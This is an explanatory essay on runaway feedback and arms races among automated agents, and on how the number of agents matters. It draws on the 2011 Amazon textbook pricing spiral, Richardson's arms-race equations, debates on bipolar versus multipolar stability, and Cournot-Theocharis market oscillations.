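# Runaway feedback and arms races between automated agents: how much the number of agents matters

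## What runaway feedback is and how the actors are counted

Runaway feedback is a process in which each response to a change makes the next response larger, so a small disturbance grows into a large one. It can arise wherever automated agents (programs that act without a person approving each step) adjust their behaviour to one another. Pricing programs can push a price far beyond what any buyer would pay, trading programs can sell because others are selling, and rivals can enter an arms race, in which each raises its effort, spending or risk because the others do. It is less clear whether the number of agents matters, including whether two are enough and whether a crowd is more or less dangerous than a pair.

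One well-documented case involved two programs. In April 2011, a researcher in the Berkeley laboratory of evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print textbook of developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones. The new copies were priced at $1,730,045.91, according to Eisen's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The next day, both prices were near $2.8 million.

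Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the two sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each rule makes sense alone. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be the cheapest by a small amount. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its long record of good ratings to attract a buyer, so it needed a margin to cover buying the book from someone else. Neither program had a check for absurd prices.

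The two factors multiply to about 1.2684. This is the loop gain, the factor by which one full round of responses multiplies a disturbance. After *n* rounds at a loop gain of *g*, a starting price *p* becomes *p* × *g*ⁿ. The published prices fit this formula closely. Two rounds from $2,198,177.95 give $3,536,675, within a dollar of the price Eisen saw at the end of his second day. Ten rounds from the same price give a figure within fifty dollars of the peak of $23,698,655.93. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), citing CNN, says Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, so ten rounds in ten days is about right.

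Nobody recorded when the climb began, but if both rules ran unchanged from a price of $100, reaching the peak would have taken 52 rounds, or between seven and eight weeks at one round a day. The price would have doubled roughly every three days. Eisen says only that somebody noticed and stepped in, while The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) says it was profnath who noticed. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much.

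The threshold in this case was very low, because against a rival that undercuts by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% makes the loop gain exceed 1. Bordeebook's 27% markup affected only how fast prices rose. With a loop gain of 1.01, prices would still have risen, but the same climb from $100 would have taken over three years of daily rounds, and somebody would surely have caught it earlier.

### The sign of the feedback

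When the loop gain is above 1, a disturbance grows with each round, and the feedback is runaway. When it is between 0 and 1, the disturbance shrinks with each round, and the feedback is damping. Engineers call runaway feedback positive, even when the result is harmful, because the response pushes in the same direction as the original change. They call damping feedback negative because the response pushes against the change. A thermostat is the usual example of negative feedback. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the heating, which warms the room.

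This makes "runaway negative feedback" a confusing phrase. In ordinary speech it means a vicious circle, such as a feud in which each insult provokes a worse one, and "negative" means that the outcome is bad. In engineering the phrase is a contradiction, because negative feedback counteracts change.

Feedback can also run away when each response pushes in the right direction but overshoots by too much. Suppose a price is $2 too high and the correction takes off $5, leaving it $3 too low. The next correction, in the same proportion, leaves it $4.50 too high. The loop gain is then −1.5. The price alternates between too high and too low because the gain is negative, and the swings grow because the gain's size is above 1. The number of agents matters here because several agents can overshoot together when they all correct the same error at the same moment, each as if it were alone.

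*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives a more general account. It defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, which can either amplify or dampen what the system does. With multiple agents, one agent's action changes the environment and the other agents' behaviour, and these changes then affect its own next action. The report cites the textbook as a simple and harmless example.

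They also distinguish agents with fixed strategies from agents that adapt. When strategies are fixed, only the actions and the surroundings change from round to round. Adaptive agents also change their strategies, at a pace that depends on settings such as the learning rate. Both booksellers used programs with fixed strategies that learned nothing, so runaway feedback does not require sophisticated agents.

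Hammond and colleagues emphasize speed. Competition forces trading firms to use programs that act much faster than the people who oversee them, so those people have little time to react when something goes wrong. They therefore expect more instability in systems "with more fast-moving AI agents". That phrase combines the number of agents with their speed, but the argument supports only an effect of speed. They also note in a footnote that in some mathematical models a few fast elements are enough to cause dramatic shifts in an otherwise slow system, which suggests that large numbers aren't necessary, although they doubt how well such models describe real systems.

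The booksellers' programs were slow, and their owners probably had weeks to check the prices. At one round a second, the same 52 rounds would have taken less than a minute. Speed of this kind doesn't affect whether a price runs away, but it determines how far the price gets before anyone stops it. By contrast, whether agents respond in turn or all at once can change the loop gain itself, as the overshooting example suggests.

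### Four different outcomes

Writers on this subject often run together four outcomes that have different causes and may depend on the number of agents in different ways.

The textbook is a case of unlimited escalation, because nothing inside the loop would have stopped it. In practice, something outside the loop always stops such escalation, whether a person, an empty budget or a cap set by a programmer.

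Agents that never settle can cycle, repeating the same path, or behave chaotically, moving irregularly while tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. Neither pattern has to escalate. For example, a price can move chaotically between $8 and $12 forever. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, in which a program estimates from past rewards how much each action is worth. Under modest conditions, a single Q-learning program will reach the best strategy, but several with partly conflicting interests can cycle forever. This may be harmless, or it may defeat the purpose of a system. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the item is really worth to them. The auction can lose this property if automated bidders never settle.

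Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that chaos can become the norm as agents are added. This is evidence that larger groups are harder to predict, but not yet that they escalate further, and it comes mostly from small abstract games with simple learning programs. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such dynamics in the most advanced AI systems.

A crash is a sudden change after a period that may have looked calm. The standard example is the 2010 "flash crash" in American shares. The loop gain can stay below 1 for a long time and then rise above it because a price has reached the level at which many programs sell, or because conditions have shifted slightly. Hammond and colleagues call such abrupt shifts "phase transitions", a term from physics, and list the arrival of new agents among the small changes that can trigger one. If so, an extra agent might matter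 a great deal at one point and hardly at all elsewhere.

The last outcome involves no runaway. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent has a reason to change what it does, and it is stable if the agents return to it after a small disturbance. A stable equilibrium can still be bad for every agent in it. For example, two rivals may each spend half their income on weapons because neither can safely cut back alone. If both booksellers had undercut each other by 0.17%, the loop gain would have been 0.9966, and the price would have halved about every 200 rounds until it reached whatever floor the sellers had set. Engineers would call this damping feedback, but it would have left both sellers worse off.

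If larger groups cooperate less in an experiment, they may have settled in a worse equilibrium. To tell whether runaway feedback also occurred, researchers need data on how each round of responses compares with the one before.

### Two ways of counting

The number of actors is debatable even in the textbook case. Amazon listed seventeen copies, but fifteen had no visible influence on the two programs, which raised the prices of the new copies into the millions while a used one was listed at $35.54. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as two or more agents connected so that each one's behaviour can depend on the others. By that definition, the market for new copies had two actors, however many sellers Amazon listed.

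Agents that do respond to one another can still be counted in two ways, by participants (accounts, sellers or running programs) or by independent decision rules. For people the two numbers are usually close, but software is easy to copy, so many participants can share one rule. Reid and colleagues use "instance" for a running agent with its own context (the instructions and information it is working from), and one specification can have any number of instances. Hammond and colleagues give an economic reason to expect many copies. The most capable AI models cost so much to build that only well-funded developers can make them, so a very large number of agents will probably run on a small number of similar models, though they note that newer developers have begun to build strong models more cheaply.

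Reid and colleagues use the term "model monoculture" for agents that have the same blind spots and errors because they share a base model, a training history or a prompt. A thousand copies of one model, shown the same news, may all sell at once. Their effect on the price is closer to that of one very large seller than to that of a thousand independent ones, because the mistakes of one copy do not cancel those of another. Many independent agents can also make the same decision at the same time without shared software if they all act on a common signal, which Reid and colleagues list as a separate case.

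Copies of one program can count as separate actors, because they can drive each other into runaway feedback. If two instances of bordeebook's program responded to each other's prices, there would be one decision rule and two participants, and the loop gain would be 1.27 times 1.27, or about 1.61. The price would go from $100 to the peak in 26 rounds. Copies cannot, however, average out each other's errors. Instances of one model may also behave differently when their owners give them different instructions, so the number of independent rules can be anywhere from one to the number of instances.

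An outside observer often cannot tell which number applies. One party can pose as many by registering identities that look independent, which is called a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues also warn that on the open internet, where no authority governs the agents, someone who deploys an agent cannot check how many of the others run on the same model. Records of real markets mostly show the number of accounts, from which it may be hard to infer the number of decision rules.

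### Four candidate answers

Eisen remarked that two sellers were enough to cause the spiral, and supposed that stranger things could happen with more. With three sellers, the outcome depends on how the third sets its price. If three programs form a ring, each responding to one other, and the newcomer uses bordeebook's markup, the loop gain rises from 1.27 to 1.61. If the newcomer undercuts as profnath does, the loop gain hardly changes. Without the ring, there is no spiral if the third seller is a person who lists a new copy at $110 and never changes the price, and profnath's program undercuts whichever new copy is cheapest. Profnath's price then stops at $109.81 and bordeebook's at $139.53.

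The research on this question supports, in different places, four answers:

1. Two agents are enough. The textbook proves that this can happen. How often it happens, and under what conditions, is still open.
2. More agents destabilise. Each newcomer adds responses to the loop, and the total may pass a threshold that a pair stays under.
3. More agents dampen. Independent errors cancel, each agent has less influence on the rest, and the chance that somebody holds steady goes up.
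4. The number matters only through other things: how strongly each agent responds, how alike the agents are, and whether they move at the same time.

Some of these claims can be true together. Two agents can be enough for runaway feedback whichever of the other claims holds, and a crowd might dampen escalation while making chaos more likely. The claim that the number of agents matters only through strength, similarity and timing is the hardest to test, because it requires adding agents while holding all three fixed. Mathematical models and simulations can be built to do that. It is harder in a real market, where a new entrant brings its own rule and speed, and quite possibly the same software as everyone else.

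## Arms-race equations with two, three and many actors

The booksellers' rules included no restraint on prices. States that arm against each other do face a restraint, because weapons cost money, and the standard mathematical model of an arms race includes it. Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather, began the model while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. It reached a wide audience only in 1960, when his book *Arms and Insecurity* was published posthumously. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares its influence to that of supply and demand curves in economics. Most later writers on arms races have started from Richardson's model, including those who disagree with it.

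### Two nations

Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two hostile nations, measured for instance by what each spends on its forces in a year. Richardson wrote the speed at which each changes as a sum of three terms:

d*x*/d*t* = *a*₁*y* − *b*₁*x* + *c*₁

d*y*/d*t* = *a*₂*x* − *b*₂*y* + *c*₂

The terms with *a* represent reaction. A nation arms faster the more its rival has, and the reaction coefficient *a* sets how much faster. The terms with *b* represent restraint, which Richardson called fatigue. The more arms a nation already has, the more their costs slow its further arming. The constant *c* represents grievance, which affects the rate of arming regardless of how many arms any nation has. An old territorial claim would make it positive, and goodwill would make it negative. Martins (2021), in *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson's Model*, interprets *c* more broadly as any outside influence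 on the budget, such as a period of prosperity.

Suppose the two nations have settled at levels where neither is changing, and the second then adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The first nation arms until the extra restraint equals the extra reaction, which happens when it has added *a*₁/*b*₁ units. The second nation answers each of those units with *a*₂/*b*₂ of its own. One full round has turned a single unit into (*a*₁*a*₂)/(*b*₁*b*₂) units, and that fraction is the loop gain. The race runs away when the product of the reaction coefficients exceeds the product of the restraint coefficients:

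*a*₁*a*₂ > *b*₁*b*₂

Real nations do not wait for each other to finish. Martins solves the equations with both moving at once, and any disturbance then turns out to be a mix of two parts, one of which always dies out. The other grows at the rate

½ [ √((*b*₁ − *b*₂)² + 4*a*₁*a*₂) − (*b*₁ + *b*₂) ]

This is positive exactly when 4*a*₁*a*₂ is larger than (*b*₁ + *b*₂)² − (*b*₁ − *b*₂)², which equals 4*b*₁*b*₂, so the condition is again *a*₁*a*₂ > *b*₁*b*₂. The quantity under the root is never negative, so two nations that follow these equations either settle or run away, without cycling.

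Two actors are therefore enough for a runaway race, even if one of them is fairly restrained. In the textbook case, the multipliers 0.9983 and 1.2706 correspond to the two ratios of reaction to restraint, and their product is above 1 although profnath's own ratio is below it. If one nation's ratio is 2, the race runs away unless the other's is below one half.

Grievance does not appear in the stability condition. It only sets the level at which spending settles in a stable race, but it helps to decide whether spending rises or falls in an unstable one. For example, two identical nations with a restraint of 1, a reaction of 1.2 and a grievance of −2 are well disposed towards each other. While their spending is equal, it changes at the rate 0.2*x* − 2, which is zero at *x* = 10. If both start at 9, they disarm faster and faster. If both start at 11, they race despite their goodwill, because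 their initial spending was high enough.

### More actors of the same kind

Martins extends the equations to *n* identical actors, each with reaction *a* to every rival, restraint *b* and grievance *c*. Each actor now has *n* − 1 rivals. When all spend the same amount *x*, the equation for each of them is

d*x*/d*t* = [(*n* − 1)*a* − *b*]*x* + *c*

The growth rate is (*n* − 1)*a* − *b*. It turns positive, and the race runs away, once *n* exceeds a critical number:

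*n* > 1 + *b*/*a*

With a restraint of 1 and a reaction of 0.4, the critical number is 3.5. Suppose also that the grievance is 6 and that time is measured in years. An actor with no rivals would settle at a spending level of 6, two actors at 10 each, and three at 30 each. The third actor's arrival therefore triples what each of the first two spends, although the race is still stable. A disturbance shrinks by half in about fourteen months with two actors, but takes about three and a half years with three. With four actors, spending no longer settles at any level and eventually doubles every three and a half years.

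If the reaction is 1.2 instead, the critical number is about 1.8, so spending runs away even with two actors. Adding more actors only makes it grow faster. Spending doubles every three and a half years with two actors, every six months with three and roughly every three months with four.

So a group can be unstable even when every pair in it is stable, as Smith also points out. With a restraint of 1 and a reaction of 0.6, any two of three nations would settle on their own, but all three together run away. Testing the nations (or programs) two at a time would miss the instability. Markets in which several sellers choose how much to produce have a similar threshold.

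Starting positions hardly matter in the long run. Martins shows that gaps between identical actors close at the rate *a* + *b* whether or not the race is stable. In a runaway race, the actors with smaller budgets therefore catch up while all the budgets grow.

For actors that differ, he relies on a standard result about matrices. Each actor has a balance, which is its total reaction to all its rivals minus its restraint, and the growth rate of the whole system lies between the smallest and largest of these balances. The race therefore runs away if every balance is positive and settles if every balance is negative. If some are positive and others are not, the balances alone do not determine the outcome.

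Martins concludes that no international system can take in an unlimited number of actors and stay stable. In these equations, no newcomer, however peaceful, can calm a race while the existing actors react to each other as strongly as before. That condition did not hold in the textbook spiral. The seller with a fixed price of $110 could stop the spiral only because profnath's program, which undercut the cheapest new copy, switched from following bordeebook to following the newcomer.

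### Divided attention

Suppose that each actor has a fixed total reaction *a* and divides it among its rivals, so that its reaction to each is *a*/(*n* − 1). The growth rate becomes

(*n* − 1) × *a*/(*n* − 1) − *b* = *a* − *b*

and the number of actors drops out. The table gives yearly growth rates for a restraint of 1. A minus sign means that disturbances die out.

| Actors | Reaction of 0.4 to each rival | Reaction of 1.2 to each rival | Total of 0.4, shared | Total of 1.2, shared |
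|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 3 | −0.2 | +1.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 4 | +0.2 | +2.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 5 | +0.6 | +3.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 10 | +2.6 | +9.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

Martins's actors respond to the sum of their rivals' arms, while actors with a fixed total respond to the average. A nation that fears all its rivals will attack together has reason to respond to the sum. A pricing program that follows the average price of its competitors has a fixed total, so adding competitors of the same kind does not change its growth rate.

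In an intermediate case, a government may watch its main rival closely and the others less. If its reaction to the second rival is half its reaction to the first, its reaction to the third is a third, and so on, the sum of its reactions grows slowly but without limit as actors join. With a reaction of 0.4 to the main rival and a restraint of 1, the race runs away at eight actors instead of four. If each reaction is half the one before it, the sum stays below 0.8, and the race is stable however many actors join. Martins's conclusion for actors that differ requires that their reactions not shrink to zero as the number of actors grows.

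Political scientists argued over divided attention long before anyone wrote the equations this way. During the Cold War they asked whether a bipolar world, dominated by two great powers, was safer than a multipolar one with several. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, held that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two poles towards many. One reason they gave is that every dispute between two blocs sets the same sides against each other, so each comes to see the other as the enemy. Among several powers, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next, which makes lasting hatred less likely, and powers outside a dispute can mediate.

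Their other reason is that a government's attention is limited. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* powers, so two powers form one pair, three form three and five form ten. Each new power reduces the share of attention a government has left for any one rival. If a government must give a rival some minimum share before it moves towards armed conflict, then with enough powers no rival will receive that much. Deutsch and Singer expected this to make the kind of spiral Richardson described less likely.

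Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in the same year. His case, which Wayman sets out in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), rested on the Cold War. Each superpower could survive a nuclear attack with enough weapons left to strike back, so neither dared to attack the other. Both were so much stronger than their allies that they could hold them in check, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Wayman contrasts this with 1914, when Germany had only one European ally, Austria-Hungary, and felt unable to abandon it in its dispute with Serbia. Waltz agreed that more powers divide a government's attention, but he thought a government watching many rivals would misjudge them, and that misjudgement leads to war.

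The two sides therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same premise. In Richardson's terms, they disagree about how quickly the reaction to each rival shrinks as rivals are added. If it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rivals, the number has no effect, so dividing attention does not by itself make many actors more stable than two. Deutsch and Singer's conclusion requires the reaction to shrink faster than that.

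Adding a power would end an arms race if it pushed each rival's share of a government's attention below the minimum needed for the government to react. If that minimum were 30%, governments would still react with four powers, when each rival gets a third of their attention, but not with five, when each gets a quarter. Reactions would also shrink faster as powers were added if governments discounted a rival's build-up because part of it was aimed at somebody else. With a total reaction of 1.2 and a restraint of 1, a race between two powers runs away. If each of three powers gives each rival half its attention and counts only half of that rival's arms as a threat, its total reaction falls to 0.6, and the race settles.

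The miscalculation Waltz describes could enter the equations in two ways. If governments that cannot watch every rival assume the worst about each, their reactions hardly shrink, and Martins's critical number applies. If they instead make more mistakes in both directions, the mistakes act as extra shocks, which widen the swings in a stable race but do not make it run away. Near the threshold, the swings also last longer. Waltz's points about deterrence and controlling allies concern restraint, so they would favour two powers even if the number of rivals had no effect on reactions.

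Martins sees his result as partial support for Waltz, but he derives it by assuming that each actor's total reaction grows with the number of rivals, which Deutsch and Singer deny.

Saperstein (1991), in *The "Long Peace"*, studied the dispute with a nonlinear model, in which responses are not simply proportional to what rivals do. He began with two competing powers and gradually connected a third, using one parameter to set the strength of the connection. He found that the range of conditions under which the competition stayed predictable shrank as the system became more complex, and concluded that a world of three powers is inherently less stable than the corresponding world of two.

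Saperstein's result concerns chaos, whereas Richardson's equations describe unlimited growth. Saperstein assumes that the change from smooth to turbulent behaviour in the model represents the change from cold war to hot war, but a competition can be unpredictable without becoming violent. His method also addresses only part of the dispute. If a third power joins and the first two respond to it without responding less to each other, the total reaction rises along with the number of powers, and the simulation cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

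### Polarity and war in the historical record

Wayman tested the rival arguments on the wars of the major powers from 1815 to 1965. He first separated power polarity from alliance polarity, which earlier writers had mixed together. The system was power-bipolar, in his terms, when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. He measured alliance polarity by how far defence pacts had gathered the major powers into blocs. The two measures had almost no correlation over the whole period, so the world could be bipolar in strength and multipolar in its alliances, or the reverse.

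When polarity is measured by strength, his evidence favours Waltz on the size of wars but not their frequency. The system was power-multipolar 34% of the time, and 27% of the wars broke out in those years, a difference that could be due to chance. Three-quarters of the wars in multipolar years were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those in bipolar years were small. This pattern weakened somewhat when he used different cutoffs.

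On alliances, Wayman's evidence favours Deutsch and Singer only in the twentieth century, when less war followed the loosening of blocs. Changes in looseness and changes in war had a correlation of −0.56. In the nineteenth century, more war followed when blocs loosened. Wayman suggests that governments then may have left their alliances because they saw a war coming and wanted to keep their options open. If so, hostility caused both the loosening and the war. He calls his analysis preliminary, and each of his correlations accounts for less than half of the variation in war.

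It is hard to draw a conclusion about the number of actors from this, because the period never had fewer than four major powers and at times had eight. "Bipolar" in his data means that two of them were much stronger than the rest, not that only two were responding to each other.

Studies that count actors have to decide which ones matter. Wayman describes how Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted clusters of allied states across the whole world and found more war when there were more possible pairings between clusters. One cluster in 1960 consisted of Finland and Mongolia, and it raised the number of pairings from 45 to 55, as much as NATO would have. Wayman doubts that such clusters affect the great powers. Similarly, the fifteen used copies on Amazon had no visible effect on the two pricing programs. Wayman also cites Charles Ostrom and John Aldrich, who counted only unaligned major powers and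 clusters containing a major power. They found support for the view that the number of independent actors may not matter very much.

Three may be a special case. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that it is the most warlike number of powers. Three powers live with the same constant tension as two, but they form three pairs instead of one, so more relationships can go wrong. Any two can combine to crush the third, which has no other ally, so each must treat cooperation between the others as a threat to its existence. Larger groups have two safeguards that three powers lack. Their members have a choice of allies, and Motin thinks uncertainty about who will side with whom makes their leaders careful.

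Motin uses three ancient examples because modern history has no clear one. He counts central wars, meaning intense wars that involve most of the great powers and may threaten the survival of at least one.

| System | Years | Central wars |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, the Seleucid Empire and Macedon | 281–202 BC | 4 |
| Wei, Wu and Shu in China | AD 214–264 | 3 |
| Eastern Wei, Western Wei and Liang in China, with their successors | AD 535–577 | 2 |

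That is about one central war every seventeen to twenty-one years. The counts involve judgement, since Motin says the whole Wei, Wu and Shu period could be counted as one long war. The three powers were also far from equal, with about 35 million people in Wei, 9.5 million in Wu and 5.5 million in Shu, so these differences in population may have mattered as much as the number of powers. Because every case has three powers, the cases alone can't show whether war would be more or less frequent with a different number.

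Some game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, reach the opposite conclusion. In the 1986 article *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner showed that systems of two to five actors can all be stable and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. Motin summarises the reasoning. Suppose three powers are about equal and one attacks another. If the attacker won, it would be too strong for the third to resist, so the third must help the victim. Every power can foresee this, so none has much to gain by attacking. Emerson Niou and his colleagues add that two powers lack this protection because nobody can rescue the weaker one when it starts to fall behind.

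Wagner and Motin disagree partly because Wagner's reasoning is about whether the powers survive, while Motin's cases are about whether they fight. Egypt, the Seleucid Empire and Macedon fought four central wars in 79 years, yet all three survived until Egypt began to collapse from within, so a system can be stable in Wagner's sense and still be very violent. The fall of Shu is harder to reconcile with Wagner's reasoning. When Wei invaded Shu in 263, Wu attacked Wei to draw its forces away, but the attacks failed and Shu surrendered the next year.

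### What the equations leave out

None of this historical evidence tests Richardson's equations directly, because the equations describe spending and do not include war. Richardson thought that runaway spending could lead to war, but Smith observes that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

The equations have no ceiling on budgets. The restraint term grows only in proportion to spending, so once reaction exceeds it, spending rises forever. Economists usually add a ceiling by including national income in the equations, and some modellers assume a fixed stock of resources. With a ceiling, groups larger than the critical number increase their spending until they can afford no more, while smaller groups level off before that point.

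Richardson's equations also leave out foresight. He said they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A government that can see where a race is heading may offer a treaty or strike early. However, foresight does not always change the equations much. Martins cites work in which both sides plan ahead to keep their losses small, and the resulting equations are nearly identical to Richardson's, with coefficients that follow from each side's aims. Foresight matters more when there is a single prize to win, as in races to build AI. Richardson's assumption suits programs with fixed rules, like the booksellers', better than it suits governments, because such programs don't plan ahead.

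Alliances change the effective number of actors. In *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, Hunter (1980) compared three nations that all oppose one another with three nations of which two are openly allied against the third. In the first case, each nation fears that the other two will combine, and the race explodes. With the alliance, arms increase until the weaker side approaches parity, but the race does not explode.

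Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. One country can do that, but if three equally strong countries all try, each needs twice as many ships as it has, however many it builds. If two of them ally and pool their fleets, each side needs only to match the other, and both can do so. Motin finds that the two weaker of three powers tend to side against the strongest, though in the last of his cases they did so only loosely. To the extent that they do, a system with three actors has two sides, and the arithmetic for two actors applies.

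The weakest part of the model is its statistical support. Richardson took the exponential growth in military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 as evidence for the model. Smith explains that this is not enough, because spending can also grow exponentially for reasons inside each country, such as pressure from arms manufacturers, or because both countries are responding to a third. Some researchers who traced the histories of particular weapons concluded that rivals' actions had little influence on their development.

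Estimating the coefficients directly has not settled the question. Researchers must choose what to measure, what response time to assume for each country and what else to control for. Their results change with these choices, and a determined researcher can keep changing them until the results match what they already believed. The restraint coefficient is also hard to interpret, because the same value could reflect economic exhaustion, slow adjustment towards a target or bureaucratic inertia.

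Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations in data on military spending over time. India and Pakistan looked like an exception because their spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted a steady action-reaction pattern. That pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, around the time both became nuclear powers. If the coefficients for one well-studied pair can change like this, nobody can say with confidence how close the number of states in a larger group is to 1 + *b*/*a*.

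## Markets and learning rules as players are added

Economists found a threshold much like Richardson's in markets where sellers aren't trying to outdo each other. In the standard model, published by Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838, several sellers of the same product each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Economists generally expected that adding sellers would move such a market smoothly from monopoly to perfect competition, where no seller is large enough to affect the price. In 1939 the Swedish economist Tord Palander showed that, under simple assumptions, the market no longer settles at an equilibrium once it has three sellers. R. D. Theocharis published the same result about twenty years later, and it is usually named after him. In *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz say Theocharis can't be blamed for the repetition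 because Palander wrote in Swedish, although Palander had presented most of the argument at an American conference in 1936.

### When all sellers reply at once

Suppose the price in dollars is 130 minus total output, and each unit costs $10 to make. A seller that produces *q* units while its rivals together produce *R* earns

(130 − *R* − *q*)*q* − 10*q* = (120 − *R* − *q*)*q*

The seller's profit is largest when *q* = ½(120 − *R*), so if the rivals produce one more unit, the seller's best output falls by half a unit. The fall is half a unit whenever demand is a straight line and the cost per unit is constant, whatever the specific numbers. In equilibrium each of *n* sellers produces 120/(*n* + 1) units, which is 40 with two sellers, 30 with three and 24 with four.

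Palander's and Theocharis's sellers don't know what the others are about to do, so each assumes that its rivals will repeat last period's output. Let all of them start *d* units above equilibrium. Each seller sees its *n* − 1 rivals producing (*n* − 1)*d* units too many, and replies with an output (*n* − 1)*d*/2 below equilibrium. One period therefore multiplies the disturbance by

−(*n* − 1)/2

The multiplier is −½ for two sellers, −1 for three and −1½ for four. The table shows each seller's output when all start four units too high.

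| Sellers | Period 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 38 | 41 | 39.5 | 40.3 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 34 | 26 | 34 | 26 | 34 | 26 | 34 | 26 |
| 4 | 28 | 18 | 33 | 10.5 | 44.3 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Two sellers settle into an equilibrium, three oscillate forever, and four swing more and more widely until they hit zero. Each of the four makes a sensible correction, but because they all adjust at the same moment, their combined correction is two and a half times the size needed.

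The sellers' outputs converge even as the market as a whole moves away from equilibrium. A seller that produces four units more than another faces four units less from its rivals than the other does, so next period it produces only two units more. The gap halves every period, however many sellers there are.

Palander stated the condition more generally. If each seller changes its output by *f*′ for every unit its rivals add, the equilibrium is stable when (*n* − 1) × |*f*′| is below 1. The critical number of sellers is then 1 + 1/|*f*′|, the same form as Martins's critical number for arms races. An unstable market oscillates rather than escalating as an arms race does, because sellers cut output when their rivals add it, while nations add arms when their rivals do.

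The threshold of three sellers changes with demand and costs, because *f*′ depends on both. *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases* (Puu, 2008) describes a market where consumers spend a fixed sum on the product whatever its price. If the sellers are identical and have constant costs, the market oscillates endlessly with four sellers, and the swings grow with five. Under the same kind of demand, even two sellers can be unstable if their costs differ enough. *Evolutionary Cournot Models with Limited Market Knowledge* (Lamantia, 2014) gives the condition: a two-seller market settles only if neither seller's unit cost is more than about 5.8 times the other's.

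### Where the swings end

Swings in output can't grow for long, because output can't fall below zero. In the sixth period of the four-seller example, the formula gives an output of about −6 units, so everyone stops producing. Each seller then expects to have the market to itself and makes the monopoly output of 60 units. Together they make 240, too many to sell at any positive price, and each loses $600. Then all of them stop again. In equilibrium, each would have earned $576 every period.

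With this limit in place, Cánovas and colleagues proved that a market of five or more sellers with equal costs ends in this two-period cycle unless total output starts at exactly the right level. The disturbance grows at first, then stays at a fixed size. Theocharis's solution, in which the swings grow forever, describes only the first few periods.

When sellers have different costs, some may also drop out. In one example, the highest price anyone would pay is $1, and two sellers with unit costs of 50 and 60 cents have settled at a price of 70 cents. A third seller with a unit cost of 75 cents can't stay in the market, but one with a cost of 65 cents can, and its arrival starts a permanent oscillation. If the newcomer's cost is 25 cents, it drives out the 60-cent seller, and the market settles again with two. In a market with two sellers whose unit costs are 70 cents and two whose costs are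 40 cents, the market can settle with just the lower-cost pair or oscillate forever, depending on how much each seller produced at the start.

So the process partly determines how many sellers matter. Knowing how many firms tried to enter would be little help in predicting which of these endings will occur.

### Moving gradually or in turn

McManus and Quandt published the first objections in 1961, arguing that the result depended on sellers jumping all the way to their best output once per period (Villanova, Paradís and colleagues, 2012, *Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets*). If sellers instead adjust continuously, each at a speed proportional to its distance from its best output, the equilibrium is stable for any number of sellers.

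To see why, suppose the sellers are identical and each produces *d* units above equilibrium. Each one's best output is then (*n* − 1)*d*/2 units below equilibrium, so each is producing (*n* + 1)*d*/2 units too much. If they adjust at speed *k*, the shared error shrinks at the rate *k*(*n* + 1)/2. It shrinks faster with more sellers because each is further from its best output and so adjusts faster. They can't overshoot, because they respond to each other's corrections as they happen.

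Most real sellers fall between jumping and gliding. If each moves a share *s* of the way to its best output every period, the multiplier becomes 1 − *s*(*n* + 1)/2, and the market settles when *n* is below 4/*s* − 1. That allows at most two sellers if they go the whole way, six if they go halfway, and 38 if they go a tenth of the way. Franklin Fisher reached the same conclusion as McManus and Quandt in the same year, and added that "the tendency to instability does rise with the number of sellers". Villanova and colleagues quote this with the comment "whatever that means", but the formula gives it a clear meaning, which is that for any fixed *s*, the market fails to settle once there are enough sellers.

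Taking turns also removes the threshold, so the instability that Palander found requires simultaneous moves as well as enough sellers. If the four sellers again start at 28 units each but reply one after another, each to the others' current output, the first cuts to 18, the second to 23, the third to 25.5 and the fourth to 26.75. After one more turn each, all are within two units of 24. Outputs converge for any number of sellers in this market, because every reply raises the same function of all the outputs, and that function has a single peak at the equilibrium.

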